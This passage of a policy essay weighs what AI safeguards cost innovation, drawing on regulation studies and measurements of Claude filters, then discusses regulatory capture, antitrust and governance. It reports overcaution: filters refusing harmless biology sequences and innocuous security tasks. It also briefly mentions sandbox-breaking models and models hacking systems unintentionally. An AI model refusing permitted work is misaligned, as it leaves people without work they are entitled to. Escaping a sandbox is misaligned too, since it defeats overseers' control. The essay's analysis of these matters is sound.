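Competing companies face a milder version of the same problem. They can warn each other that agents escaped from a certain kind of test environment, and withhold the exact method until everyone has fixed the flaw. They have less reason to share how close they are to their next breakthrough, because sharing that could make rivals cut corners to keep up.

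Because a company can use secrecy to hide an embarrassing failure, it shouldn't be the only one to decide what is too dangerous to publish. Evaluators could see the full incident report, other developers could see a version with enough detail to check their own systems, and the public could see a summary of what happened, who was affected and what the company has changed.

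## What safeguards cost innovation

The costs in the start-up and frontier developer example were illustrative. Since the 1970s, economists have measured what rules cost other industries, and AI companies and outside testers now measure the drawbacks of safeguards in AI models. Most of the economists counted drugs, patents or apps that never appeared. Few also counted the injuries the rules prevented, so readers can easily mistake the costs they found for a net loss.

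### Approval before sale

Until 1962 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to block a new drug whose maker hadn't shown it was safe. That year Congress removed the time limit and required companies to prove that a drug worked. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted the drugs with a chemical formula nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

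The drop could have had other causes, so Peltzman built a model from 15 years of earlier data. It predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already on the market. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but the actual number was 25 lower. He also found that the United States had 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

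Peltzman's model is based on only fifteen observations, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model explains nearly all of that earlier fall, but the British comparison is more reassuring because it doesn't depend on the model. Together, the model and the comparison are fairly good evidence that the law greatly reduced the number of new drugs.

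It is harder to say whether this hurt patients. Peltzman estimated that it did, by about as much as a 5–10% tax on drugs would have, and he reached a similar conclusion when he used experts' opinions of the drugs instead of sales. But his paper doesn't cover drug safety. The FDA also later had about 3,400 older products reviewed and judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective, so some of the missing drugs were probably no loss.

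*Peltzman Revisited* gives another reason not to judge a rule by the number of new products. After 2017, lower barriers to making generic drugs discouraged innovation, but patients gained more from cheaper drugs than they lost from reduced innovation. The paper also estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits, which suggests that the harm from a slow review depends heavily on which products are waiting for approval.

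In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied medical device innovation and injuries together. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The riskiest devices need clinical evidence, and getting one approved cost firms $75 million on average, according to a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young companies. Makers of medium-risk devices usually only have to show that a new device is much like an existing one, which on average cost $24 million and took ten months. Makers of the lowest-risk devices generally only have to register.

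The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class. Rogers compared 12 types that moved from the top class to the middle, and 56 that moved from the middle to the bottom, with similar devices that stayed where they were. He chose the comparison devices in three ways and found no sign that the groups' trends were already diverging before the moves.

When devices left the top class, patents and applications for new devices rose by 140–337%, depending on the comparison. The number of new firms entering each year rose from about 0.1 to 0.7 per device type. Serious injuries and deaths also rose, but the increase could have been due to chance. When devices moved to the bottom class, serious injuries fell and patents rose by 62%, though the rise in patents wasn't statistically significant in the comparison Rogers prefers.

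Less regulation made medical devices safer. Rogers's explanation is that FDA clearance had given makers a defence in court, which they lost when clearance was no longer required. The improvement was concentrated among large firms, which can't easily escape a big judgment by going bankrupt.

These results are encouraging for relaxing rules, but they apply to established devices that the FDA already thought fairly safe. Only 12 device types left the top class, so a moderate increase in injuries could go unnoticed. Rogers himself argues that relaxing rules early, while people are still learning how a technology fails, can make it more dangerous. A frontier model is at that early stage, but a model that thousands of clinics have used for three years may be past it.

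### Small firms and fixed burdens

In France before 2018, a firm that reached 50 employees took on many new duties, including setting up a works council and spending a minimum amount on training (*Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations*, 2021). Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this threshold to test whether firms innovate less when growth would bring them more rules. Their sample had 182,347 firms, according to IDP's *Regulation and Innovation*.

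Firms normally patent more when demand for their products grows. Firms with just under 50 employees increased their patenting much less, presumably because success would have pushed them past that threshold. The economists fitted a model of the whole economy to this pattern and estimated that the rules reduced innovation by 5.4% and hurt consumers as much as a 2.2% cut in their consumption would.

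The losses were confined to minor improvements. Aghion and colleagues suggest that a firm near the threshold that still decides to innovate will aim for something big enough to outweigh the burden of the extra rules. Their estimate covers only costs, and they say the rules could still have net benefits if society values job security very highly.

AI thresholds could have a similar effect, but that depends largely on the size of the burden relative to the firm. A company with fifty employees is small, whereas California's additional duties for frontier developers start at $500 million in annual revenue. Few companies that size would limit their growth to avoid writing a safety report.

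The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018 and applied to almost anyone whose app collected Europeans' personal data, including hobbyists. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the app market, the paper estimated that the law reduced both total app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

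A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) points out that the study had no control group of apps the law didn't affect, and argues that the study probably overstates how many apps the law removed. This is a serious criticism, because if Google had deleted old apps in the same months for its own reasons, the study would have counted those deletions as an effect of the GDPR. The fall in new apps is harder to explain that way, but it could also have other causes, such as an increasingly crowded market.

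The remaining apps became less intrusive, as the law intended, but Janßen and colleagues don't put a value on that benefit, so someone who cares a lot about privacy could accept all their numbers and still think the law worthwhile.

### Liability

Letting people sue after an accident can also stop a useful product from being made, though it is sometimes presented as a gentler alternative to requiring approval because nobody has to wait for permission.

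In the early 1990s, after a maker of jaw implants had gone bankrupt, injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. DuPont and other suppliers earned very little from implants and could lose a great deal in court, so they stopped selling to many implant makers. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that the increase in suppliers' risk greatly reduced innovation in implants but had no significant effect on the suppliers' own patenting of polymers.

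A frontier developer that sells model access to a hospital start-up is in a position similar to DuPont's. If courts made the developer pay for every medical mistake the start-up made, the developer might well refuse medical customers and keep selling to everyone else, which would do little harm to its own research.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study by Galasso and Luo, found that lawsuits made medical device firms less likely to launch new products in the affected category. Even firms that hadn't been sued launched fewer. The effect didn't spread to other categories. The firms didn't patent any less, so a study that looked only at patents would have missed the drop in product launches.

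This is consistent with Rogers. The device makers he studied controlled the design of their products, so they could respond to the threat of lawsuits by making the products safer. A supplier of raw material has little control over an implant's design, so its easiest response is to leave the market. Liability therefore seems most useful when it falls on whoever can prevent the accident, which for AI is sometimes the developer and sometimes the hospital.

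### Can strict rules spur innovation?

Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules can make companies more competitive. He reasoned that managers overlook many ways to save energy or materials, and that a good rule pushes them to look for these savings. This claim is called the Porter hypothesis. Its weak version is that rules encourage some innovation, mostly in ways of complying, and its strong version is that the gains from innovation exceed the cost of complying. Porter also thought that rules work better when they set a goal and let companies choose the method.

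The weak version of the Porter hypothesis, that environmental rules spur innovation, has decent support. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American industries spent more on research after their environmental compliance costs rose, but didn't obtain more patents. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013), a review of two decades of studies by Stefan Ambec and colleagues, found fairly clear evidence for the weak version and mixed evidence for the strong one, that such rules also make firms more competitive. Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb (2018) combined results from 103 publications on environmental rules and competitiveness. Many of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and positive effects were more likely for countries or regions than for individual firms.

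So it would be rash to promise AI companies that safety rules will pay for themselves. It is much safer to predict that a particular safeguard will cost less once engineers have a reason to work on it, as has already happened with one of the best-documented safeguards in AI.

### What filters cost

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These smaller AI systems read users' requests and the model's answers. The 2025 version needed 23% more computing power than running the model alone and refused 0.38% of ordinary requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, say that the extra computing and the refusals limited its practical use.

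Their newer system works in two stages. The first adds very little computation because it reuses calculations the main model did while writing its answer. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that is more accurate but needs more computation, so only a small part of the traffic goes through both. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat it, nobody found one method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons.

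Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold saving in computing, measured against an intermediate version that used about 50% more computing than the older design. If the older design still added 23% to computing, the new system adds roughly 1% (23% × 1.5 ÷ 40). This estimate is rough because the models have changed since then, but the saving is clearly large.

An average can also hide a large burden on a few people. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the older filters blocked 1.5% of harmless chemistry questions in a fairly easy set, but 26% in a graduate-level set. Most customers would never have noticed the filters, but a research chemist might have found them maddening. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the filters weren't good enough at chemistry.

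*BioFirewall* (2026) compares how often three Claude models refused to deal with biological sequences, some of them for toxins and others harmless:

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Haiku 4.5 refused neither toxins nor harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 but far fewer harmless sequences, about 7 in 100 compared with 38. So safeguards that give about the same protection can differ a lot in how often they block honest users. These tests don't show that the models recognised the toxins, though, since a model can refuse because the topic seems suspicious.

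### Sending requests to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters passed most requests about biology, chemistry and hacking to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 rather than simply refusing them. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted that the filters were "still stricter than would be ideal".

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers found larger effects on difficult work. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, the weaker model stepped in on about 8% of tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 declined about 35% of the tasks. It completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the success rate was 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over. These were different tasks, so the gap may overstate or understate the safeguard's effect.

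Another firm, Vals AI, measured how much a fallback model helped. The system scored 93.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 declined, but only 55.6% when every refusal counted as a failure. On these questions, a second-best answer was nearly as good as the best one. The fallback may help much less with a research problem that only the strongest model can solve.

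Security workers complained about Fable 5's filters in the first few days. SC Media reports that Valentina Palmiotti of IBM told her followers the model rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post, and that the security veteran Matt Suiche said a request to "write secure code" triggered the filters. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that his routine work investigating break-ins went to the weaker model. These are reports from a few experts, and nobody seems to have counted how many defensive tasks failed because of the filters. Selected defenders could use Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, but a hospital's two-person security team probably couldn't get access.

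According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for better filters would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. In August it retrained the filter, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. People could then ask about their lab results, but Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

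The main reason to think that delaying innovation leads to deaths is that it delays new medicines. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had made parts of its own drug design work about ten times faster. If designing a molecule normally takes five months, a tenfold speed-up saves four and a half. That is short compared with the years of trials that follow, but the saving applies to every drug a company tries to design. Anthropic has since opened a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive filters.

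Newer models give a better idea of safeguards' lasting effect on performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, as two configurations of the same model. TechSpot reports that on a test of command-line programming, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its general safeguards and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% with more permissive ones. The earlier Fable 5 had scored 42%. On this test, then, the stricter safeguards lowered the score by about 5 points, while the move from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 raised it by about 14.

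The burden of safeguards is still falling. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the number of blocked requests fell by 55% in early tests of Fable 5.2, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards no weaker than the old ones. But Anthropic now also uses fallbacks for some requests to its cheaper Opus 5 and 5.5 models, and it blocks a few kinds of request outright, including attempts to extract a model's reasoning.

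### Withdrawing a model from everyone

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did so because a jailbreak worked on Fable 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked this technique in more than 99% of cases.

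The withdrawal lasted 19 days and affected every user. At Anthropic's figure of 5% of sessions, the fallback system would need 380 days (19 ÷ 0.05) to divert as many sessions from Fable 5. Customers could still use older models, but people using Fable 5 to write tax software lost as much as people using it to look for security flaws, and so did the defenders who had just received Mythos 5.

The government's choice is easier to defend if officials feared that criminals were about to use the jailbreak widely. Blocking every user is quick, and nobody has to work out first which ones are dangerous. However, the eventual remedy was a better filter, which would have harmed far fewer users if it had existed on 12 June. An advance agreement allowing a developer to switch off only the affected abilities within hours might have provided most of the same protection.

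Customers may also doubt they can rely on a model that could suddenly become unavailable. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government now effectively licenses frontier models, even though the official framework is voluntary. Companies can plan for a 30-day review more easily than for a rule they don't know about.

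### What compliance costs

Forecasts of what the EU's AI Act would cost vary widely. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that for a high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000–7,000 and verification another €3,000–7,500, together 5–9% of the system's price. The study behind these figures also estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000–330,000 to create one, which is more than the price of the AI system.

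The same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the Commission's study, replied that this estimate misused their figures by applying the highest possible cost to all AI investment, although the Commission expected only 5–15% of AI systems to count as high-risk and many companies already did some of what the law would require.

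The reply is convincing on the main point. If 10% of systems are high-risk, the estimated cost falls from €31 billion to about €3 billion. But the cost of a quality management system is still a good reason to worry about small firms with one product. Both sides made their forecasts before the EU added its rules for general-purpose models, so neither figure is much use for estimating the cost to frontier developers.

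California's privacy agency initially estimated that its proposed rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost about $3.5 billion in the first year. After deciding more carefully who and what the rules should cover, it narrowed them and reduced the estimate to about $1.2 billion. That saving is larger than the amount at stake in most disputes about the cost of a single requirement.

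California's law on frontier models is much less demanding. Its full duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which have to publish a safety framework, report on each major new model and tell the state about critical incidents. Hiring ten people for this at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, less than 1% of that revenue. This is a guess, and a company might spend more on lawyers, but the cost would have to be many times larger to slow the company's development of new models.

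### What missing safeguards cost

Incident counts are a poor measure of the harm that safeguards are meant to prevent. Stanford University's AI Index found 233 incidents for 2024 in the AI Incident Database, 56% more than in 2023. The database relies on news reports, so some of the increase may reflect greater press attention. The database also counts a fake video and a fatal accident as one incident each.

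Losses from individual failures are more informative. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once. It afterwards promised to release updates in stages, a safeguard that delays them for most customers by only hours or days.

Emergency repairs take a lot of staff time even if attackers do little damage. In late 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a small piece of free software that an enormous number of programs contain. One US government department spent 33,000 hours responding to it, according to the federal Cyber Safety Review Board, or about a year's work for 16 people. If AI models find such flaws much faster than people can repair them, repairs will take even more staff time, which is a good argument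 for giving defenders early access to the models.

A company that loses trust can lose its whole business. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and said the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. A year later General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis. GM blamed rising costs and competition, so the accident was probably only part of the reason. Cruise's rival Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand.

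The illustrative frontier developer spent $18.2 million on safety checks and lost another $100 million by waiting 30 days. To justify the whole $118.2 million, the safety programme would have to reduce the chance of a CrowdStrike-sized accident, with losses of $5.4 billion, by 2.2 percentage points. Without the wait, a reduction of 0.34 points would be enough. Both reductions are plausible for a model that controls large numbers of computers, but the smaller one is much easier to believe. If the accident also killed people, even smaller reductions would justify the programme.

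### How much of this applies to AI

Of these studies, Peltzman's is the easiest for opponents of AI regulation to misuse. The 1962 law added a requirement to prove that drugs *work*, and the FDA had already kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in Europe, off the American market under the older rules. An equivalent AI law would make developers prove that a model is useful before selling it, which is not what supporters of shared safeguards want. The lack of a deadline is still relevant to AI, because a regulator that can take as long as it likes may well do similar damage.

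The privacy study is a good warning against applying the same duties to every company, but it is a poor guide to rules for five or ten very large ones. The French study suggests that a threshold will discourage small improvements more than breakthroughs. This is somewhat reassuring for people who hope for new medicines, but labour rules and model tests are different enough that the finding is not strong evidence about AI. Rogers's work probably applies best to older AI systems with a good safety record, for which regulators could relax checks before sale and rely more on liability.

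On present evidence, the safeguards that hinder innovation most are long or open-ended waits, withdrawals that affect every user, and filters that block a whole field such as biology. Such broad filters have little effect on the average user but greatly hinder the people whose work might matter most. Narrow filters, incident reports and tests during training hinder innovation far less. A filter that adds about 1% to computing costs and wrongly stops one request in 2,000 can't be a serious obstacle to innovation, unless those requests all come from the same laboratories.

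Nobody has yet measured how much good research AI safeguards prevent. Benchmark scores don't measure this, because a blocked scientist may rephrase the question, use another model or give up. Anthropic could measure it through its programme for life scientists, which gives verified scientists a less strict filter. Suppose 400 laboratories qualify but the company can admit only 200 in the first six months. It could choose them by lottery and then compare how many drug candidates, experiments and papers the two groups produce. Outside testers could try to extract dangerous information under each filter. If the admitted laboratories produced 20% more with the less strict filter, and the testers extracted no more dangerous information with it, the stricter filter would be very hard to defend for verified scientists.

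Such a trial could settle the argument about filters fairly quickly. It couldn't show how often safeguards prevent a catastrophe, because with luck neither group would have one. To study that, researchers would have to track near misses across many developers for years and, where safe, introduce a safeguard at some companies before others, much as Rogers compared devices that changed class with devices that didn't.

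## Who should run shared safeguards, and what holds companies to them

If a trial introduced a safeguard at some AI companies before others, whoever decided which went first would have power over competing companies. So would anyone who wrote a common test or decided who could read incident reports. People who support shared safeguards still disagree about who should have this power and what should happen to a company that breaks its commitments.

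### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

*Regulatory capture* occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is normal, writing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry".

Safety standards are a convenient tool for capture. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American states and cities adopt as law, voted on whether to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside buildings. Companies that made steel conduit said that plastic could burn and give off toxic fumes, and they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. The proposal failed, 394 to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* that the steel companies had no immunity from antitrust law. This kind of capture is hard to recognise because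 the hazard can be real, as the fumes may well have been.

Some people suspect AI companies of something similar. Three days after Amodei asked that rivals be allowed to coordinate a slowdown, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies seeking both regulations and an antitrust exemption were "asking for barriers to entry". He was speaking for himself and didn't name Anthropic, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The administration later called the bid for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

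Which companies were present when the rules were agreed is more revealing than suspicion about their motives, since an honest company and a cynical one could ask for the same exemption. In August 2026 the US government agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models at a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy, which is understandable because they can't prepare for the rules without being allowed to read them.

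OpenAI had published its own plan for a federal law in June. Khan (2026) notes in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the plan included a "reverse federalism" that would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI already has to comply with California's law, so a national copy would require little more of it. Even an honest company may leave the rules that would hurt it most out of its draft.

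There is also good evidence against the charge, because large AI companies often fight safety rules. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor then vetoed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later helped fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law. If safety rules were mainly a gift to the biggest companies, their leaders would presumably spend less money resisting them.

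Many people who want regulation also have nothing to gain from shutting out start-ups. On 24 September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states and territories, called on Congress to regulate AI at once. They wrote to the four party leaders in the House and Senate, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists what they thought any federal law must include:

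- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts in model safety;
- government-led investigation of incidents, with public findings;
- leaders who can make critical safety decisions free from the pressure to maximise profit;
- international cooperation to pace AI and prevent harmful superintelligence;
- no override of state laws, and full power for state officials to enforce federal ones.

An AI company trying to capture its regulator would be unlikely to ask for public findings or dozens of extra enforcers. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that AI companies shouldn't be left to police themselves (Nguyen (2026), in *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence*). The attorneys general have an interest of their own, since their last demand protects their powers, and most of them are Democrats addressing a Republican Congress. But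 none of the five demands would protect large developers from smaller competitors.

Whether a rule favours large companies depends mostly on its design. A duty that costs every developer $5 million a year takes 25% of revenue from a lab that earns $20 million, and 0.025% from one that earns $20 billion. A threshold at $500 million in revenue, like California's, removes most of that problem. Pacing is different because if the law stops everyone from training models beyond a certain capability, newcomers can catch up with the leaders but can't overtake them, even if everyone means well. Ferguson's worry is therefore reasonable about limits on capability, but much less so about incident reports.

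### Developers as judges of their own safeguards

Companies can also control the rules without lobbying, because much AI safety regulation starts from documents they write about themselves. In a *frontier safety framework*, a developer defines levels of dangerous capability and commits to particular safeguards once a model reaches them.

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) objects that the developer chooses which risks to consider, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. Under an international engineering standard, safety means freedom from intolerable risk, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. Computer security usually means enforcing a policy that the system's owner has written. Singhal argues that the frameworks provide security rather than safety. He compares this to a gun locked in a safe that only its owner can open. The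 gun is secure, but whether anyone gets shot depends on the owner and on the laws, training and norms that govern people with guns.

The title refers to the belief that a system is safe because its makers have given the model a conscience. Singhal points out that people supplied the model's training data, ranked its answers, wrote its principles and chose its thresholds. When a company says that a model "went rogue", he thinks it is attributing a gap in human judgment to the machine. He wants incident reports to include who decided what, as well as what the model did.

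The objection matters because two developers can both keep their promises yet offer very different protection. Suppose one promises extra safeguards once a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and another sets the threshold at 60%. Both then train models that complete 40%. The first developer adds the safeguards and the second doesn't, but an auditor who only checks each company against its own framework would pass them both.

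Singhal accepts that safeguards on models are necessary but leaves open how well the frameworks work. His argument also makes the alternative look easier than it is. Aviation regulators can tell aircraft makers to keep catastrophic failures below about one per billion flight hours because engineers can estimate the failure rates of parts. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe nearly as well, so a regulator who took over the thresholds would have to ask the developers how to interpret the numbers. Still, it would be better if someone other than the developer had to agree that 60% is low enough.

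He proposes letting developers choose whether to register their training practices with a public authority. Those that register would have to meet a recognised standard, while those that don't would have to prove that their model did not cause a reported harm. That may often be impossible to prove, so nearly every developer would register, which is presumably what he intends. But the rule could be hard on a small lab that keeps few records and is blamed for harm caused by another company's model.

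### What competitors may agree on

If companies can't be trusted to judge themselves, they might judge each other or agree on a common minimum standard. American antitrust law limits both options because it forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between companies, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*. Whoever sues must show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, for instance by creating a product that none of them could have made alone. The court then considers whether they could have achieved this in a less restrictive way, and weighs the harm against the benefit.

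This procedure doesn't easily accommodate safety benefits. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that competition on price would encourage cheap and dangerous work. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to consider that argument. It held that companies may defend an agreement by showing that it promotes competition, but not by claiming that competition itself is bad for the public. If AI developers agreed to train more slowly because racing is dangerous, their defence would resemble the engineers' and might fail for the same reason.

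Judges have some reason for this attitude. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing for years not to compete in developing devices to reduce smog. The carmakers had presented their joint programme as cooperation on a public problem. They settled without admitting wrongdoing, but the case shows how companies could use a safety agreement to delay safety measures.

Different agreements between AI developers would probably fare differently:

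| Agreement | Likely position under antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Warning each other about accidents and attacks | Usually lawful, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Building a common test | Usually lawful, if newcomers can use it on fair terms |
| Requiring minimum safeguards before release | Uncertain, and harder to defend if small rivals can't meet them |
| Limiting training or agreeing on release dates | Risky, because the companies would be agreeing not to compete |

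Companies that want reassurance can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*. They describe their plan, and the department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge it. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange cybersecurity information. Even after issuing a letter, the department can change its mind, and customers, rivals and state attorneys general can still sue.

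The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) asked antitrust experts whether developers need special protection to coordinate a slower rollout. Most didn't want Congress to create an exemption, and the most common answer was that the agencies should provide guidance instead. One asked for prompt answers to requests for review letters. Another cited the engineers' case to argue that agencies have no business weighing safety against competition. A third wrote "But please, no exemption" but wished they had more confidence in today's agencies. At least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber is a business lobby, it picked the experts, and it doesn't say how many answered, so the survey is better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many people hold them. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests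 (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

Guidance looks sufficient for incident warnings and common tests, but much less adequate for pacing. In September, the lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois safety laws asked developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify (New York State Assembly). The developers' lawyers could reasonably reply that signing it might get the companies sued. The simplest solution is for the government to set the limit itself. A company that waits 60 days because federal law requires it hasn't conspired with anyone and needs no antitrust exemption.

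### Industry, government, independent bodies or a treaty

The main reason to let industry run its own safeguards is that the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies. The best precedent is probably the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit every nuclear plant in the country, grade each one in private and share what they learn with the others. But the institute had limited power by itself. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the managers to fix the plant's problems. The government shut the plant in 1987, after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

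A government can close a plant. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* mentions two other advantages, access to classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear defence, which no private company can replicate. But governments often lack staff who understand the product, and end up relying on the company. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

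Auditors avoid some of these problems if they are independent of the companies they audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested this with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For half the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

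That is unusually strong evidence, because the groups differed systematically only in who chose, paid and checked the auditor. An AI evaluation calls for more judgment than measuring smoke, so an auditor has even more room to please the client. Paying into a common fund and letting somebody else assign the auditors would be fairly cheap for AI companies.

An international body could stop developers from moving to the country with the weakest rules. But it would depend on governments letting inspectors in, and governments can change their minds. North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. Although the inspectors couldn't prevent the test, their expulsion gave other countries a useful warning.

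Several bodies can share the work. Companies are well placed to run a warning system for attacks, because speed and technical detail matter most there. But they are poorly suited to deciding how much risk other people should bear, so legislators or a regulator, whom voters can at least replace, should set the minimum safety standard. Auditors whom the companies didn't choose should check that companies meet it. International inspectors could begin with facts they can verify without much trust, such as whether a large data centre is running.

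### The White House accord

The United States has so far chosen something close to industry control. On 29 September 2026, President Trump had lunch at the White House with technology executives, including Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman. He then took questions for about half an hour with the executives standing behind him. The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the Hugging Face break-in.

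He then released a one-page accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI had signed it. Microsoft and Amazon had not. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* sets out its four commitments:

1. An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's systems for controlling and monitoring its AI are working as intended.
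2. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the auditors and the control teams, and receives their reports.
3. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
4. An internal team makes sure that all of these controls are working as intended.

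The words "as intended" are open to Singhal's objection, because the company decides what is intended. An auditor could find that a weak monitoring system works as designed. The reports also go to the board, and none of the four commitments requires sharing them with the public, a regulator or other developers, so the accord creates little *shared* infrastructure.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but nobody announced any penalty for breaking it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. If people misused AI, he said, "we are going to nab them", and he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that could do it. He left out the FTC, the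 agency most likely to act against a company that breaks a public promise.

The people involved interpreted the accord differently. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start. Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

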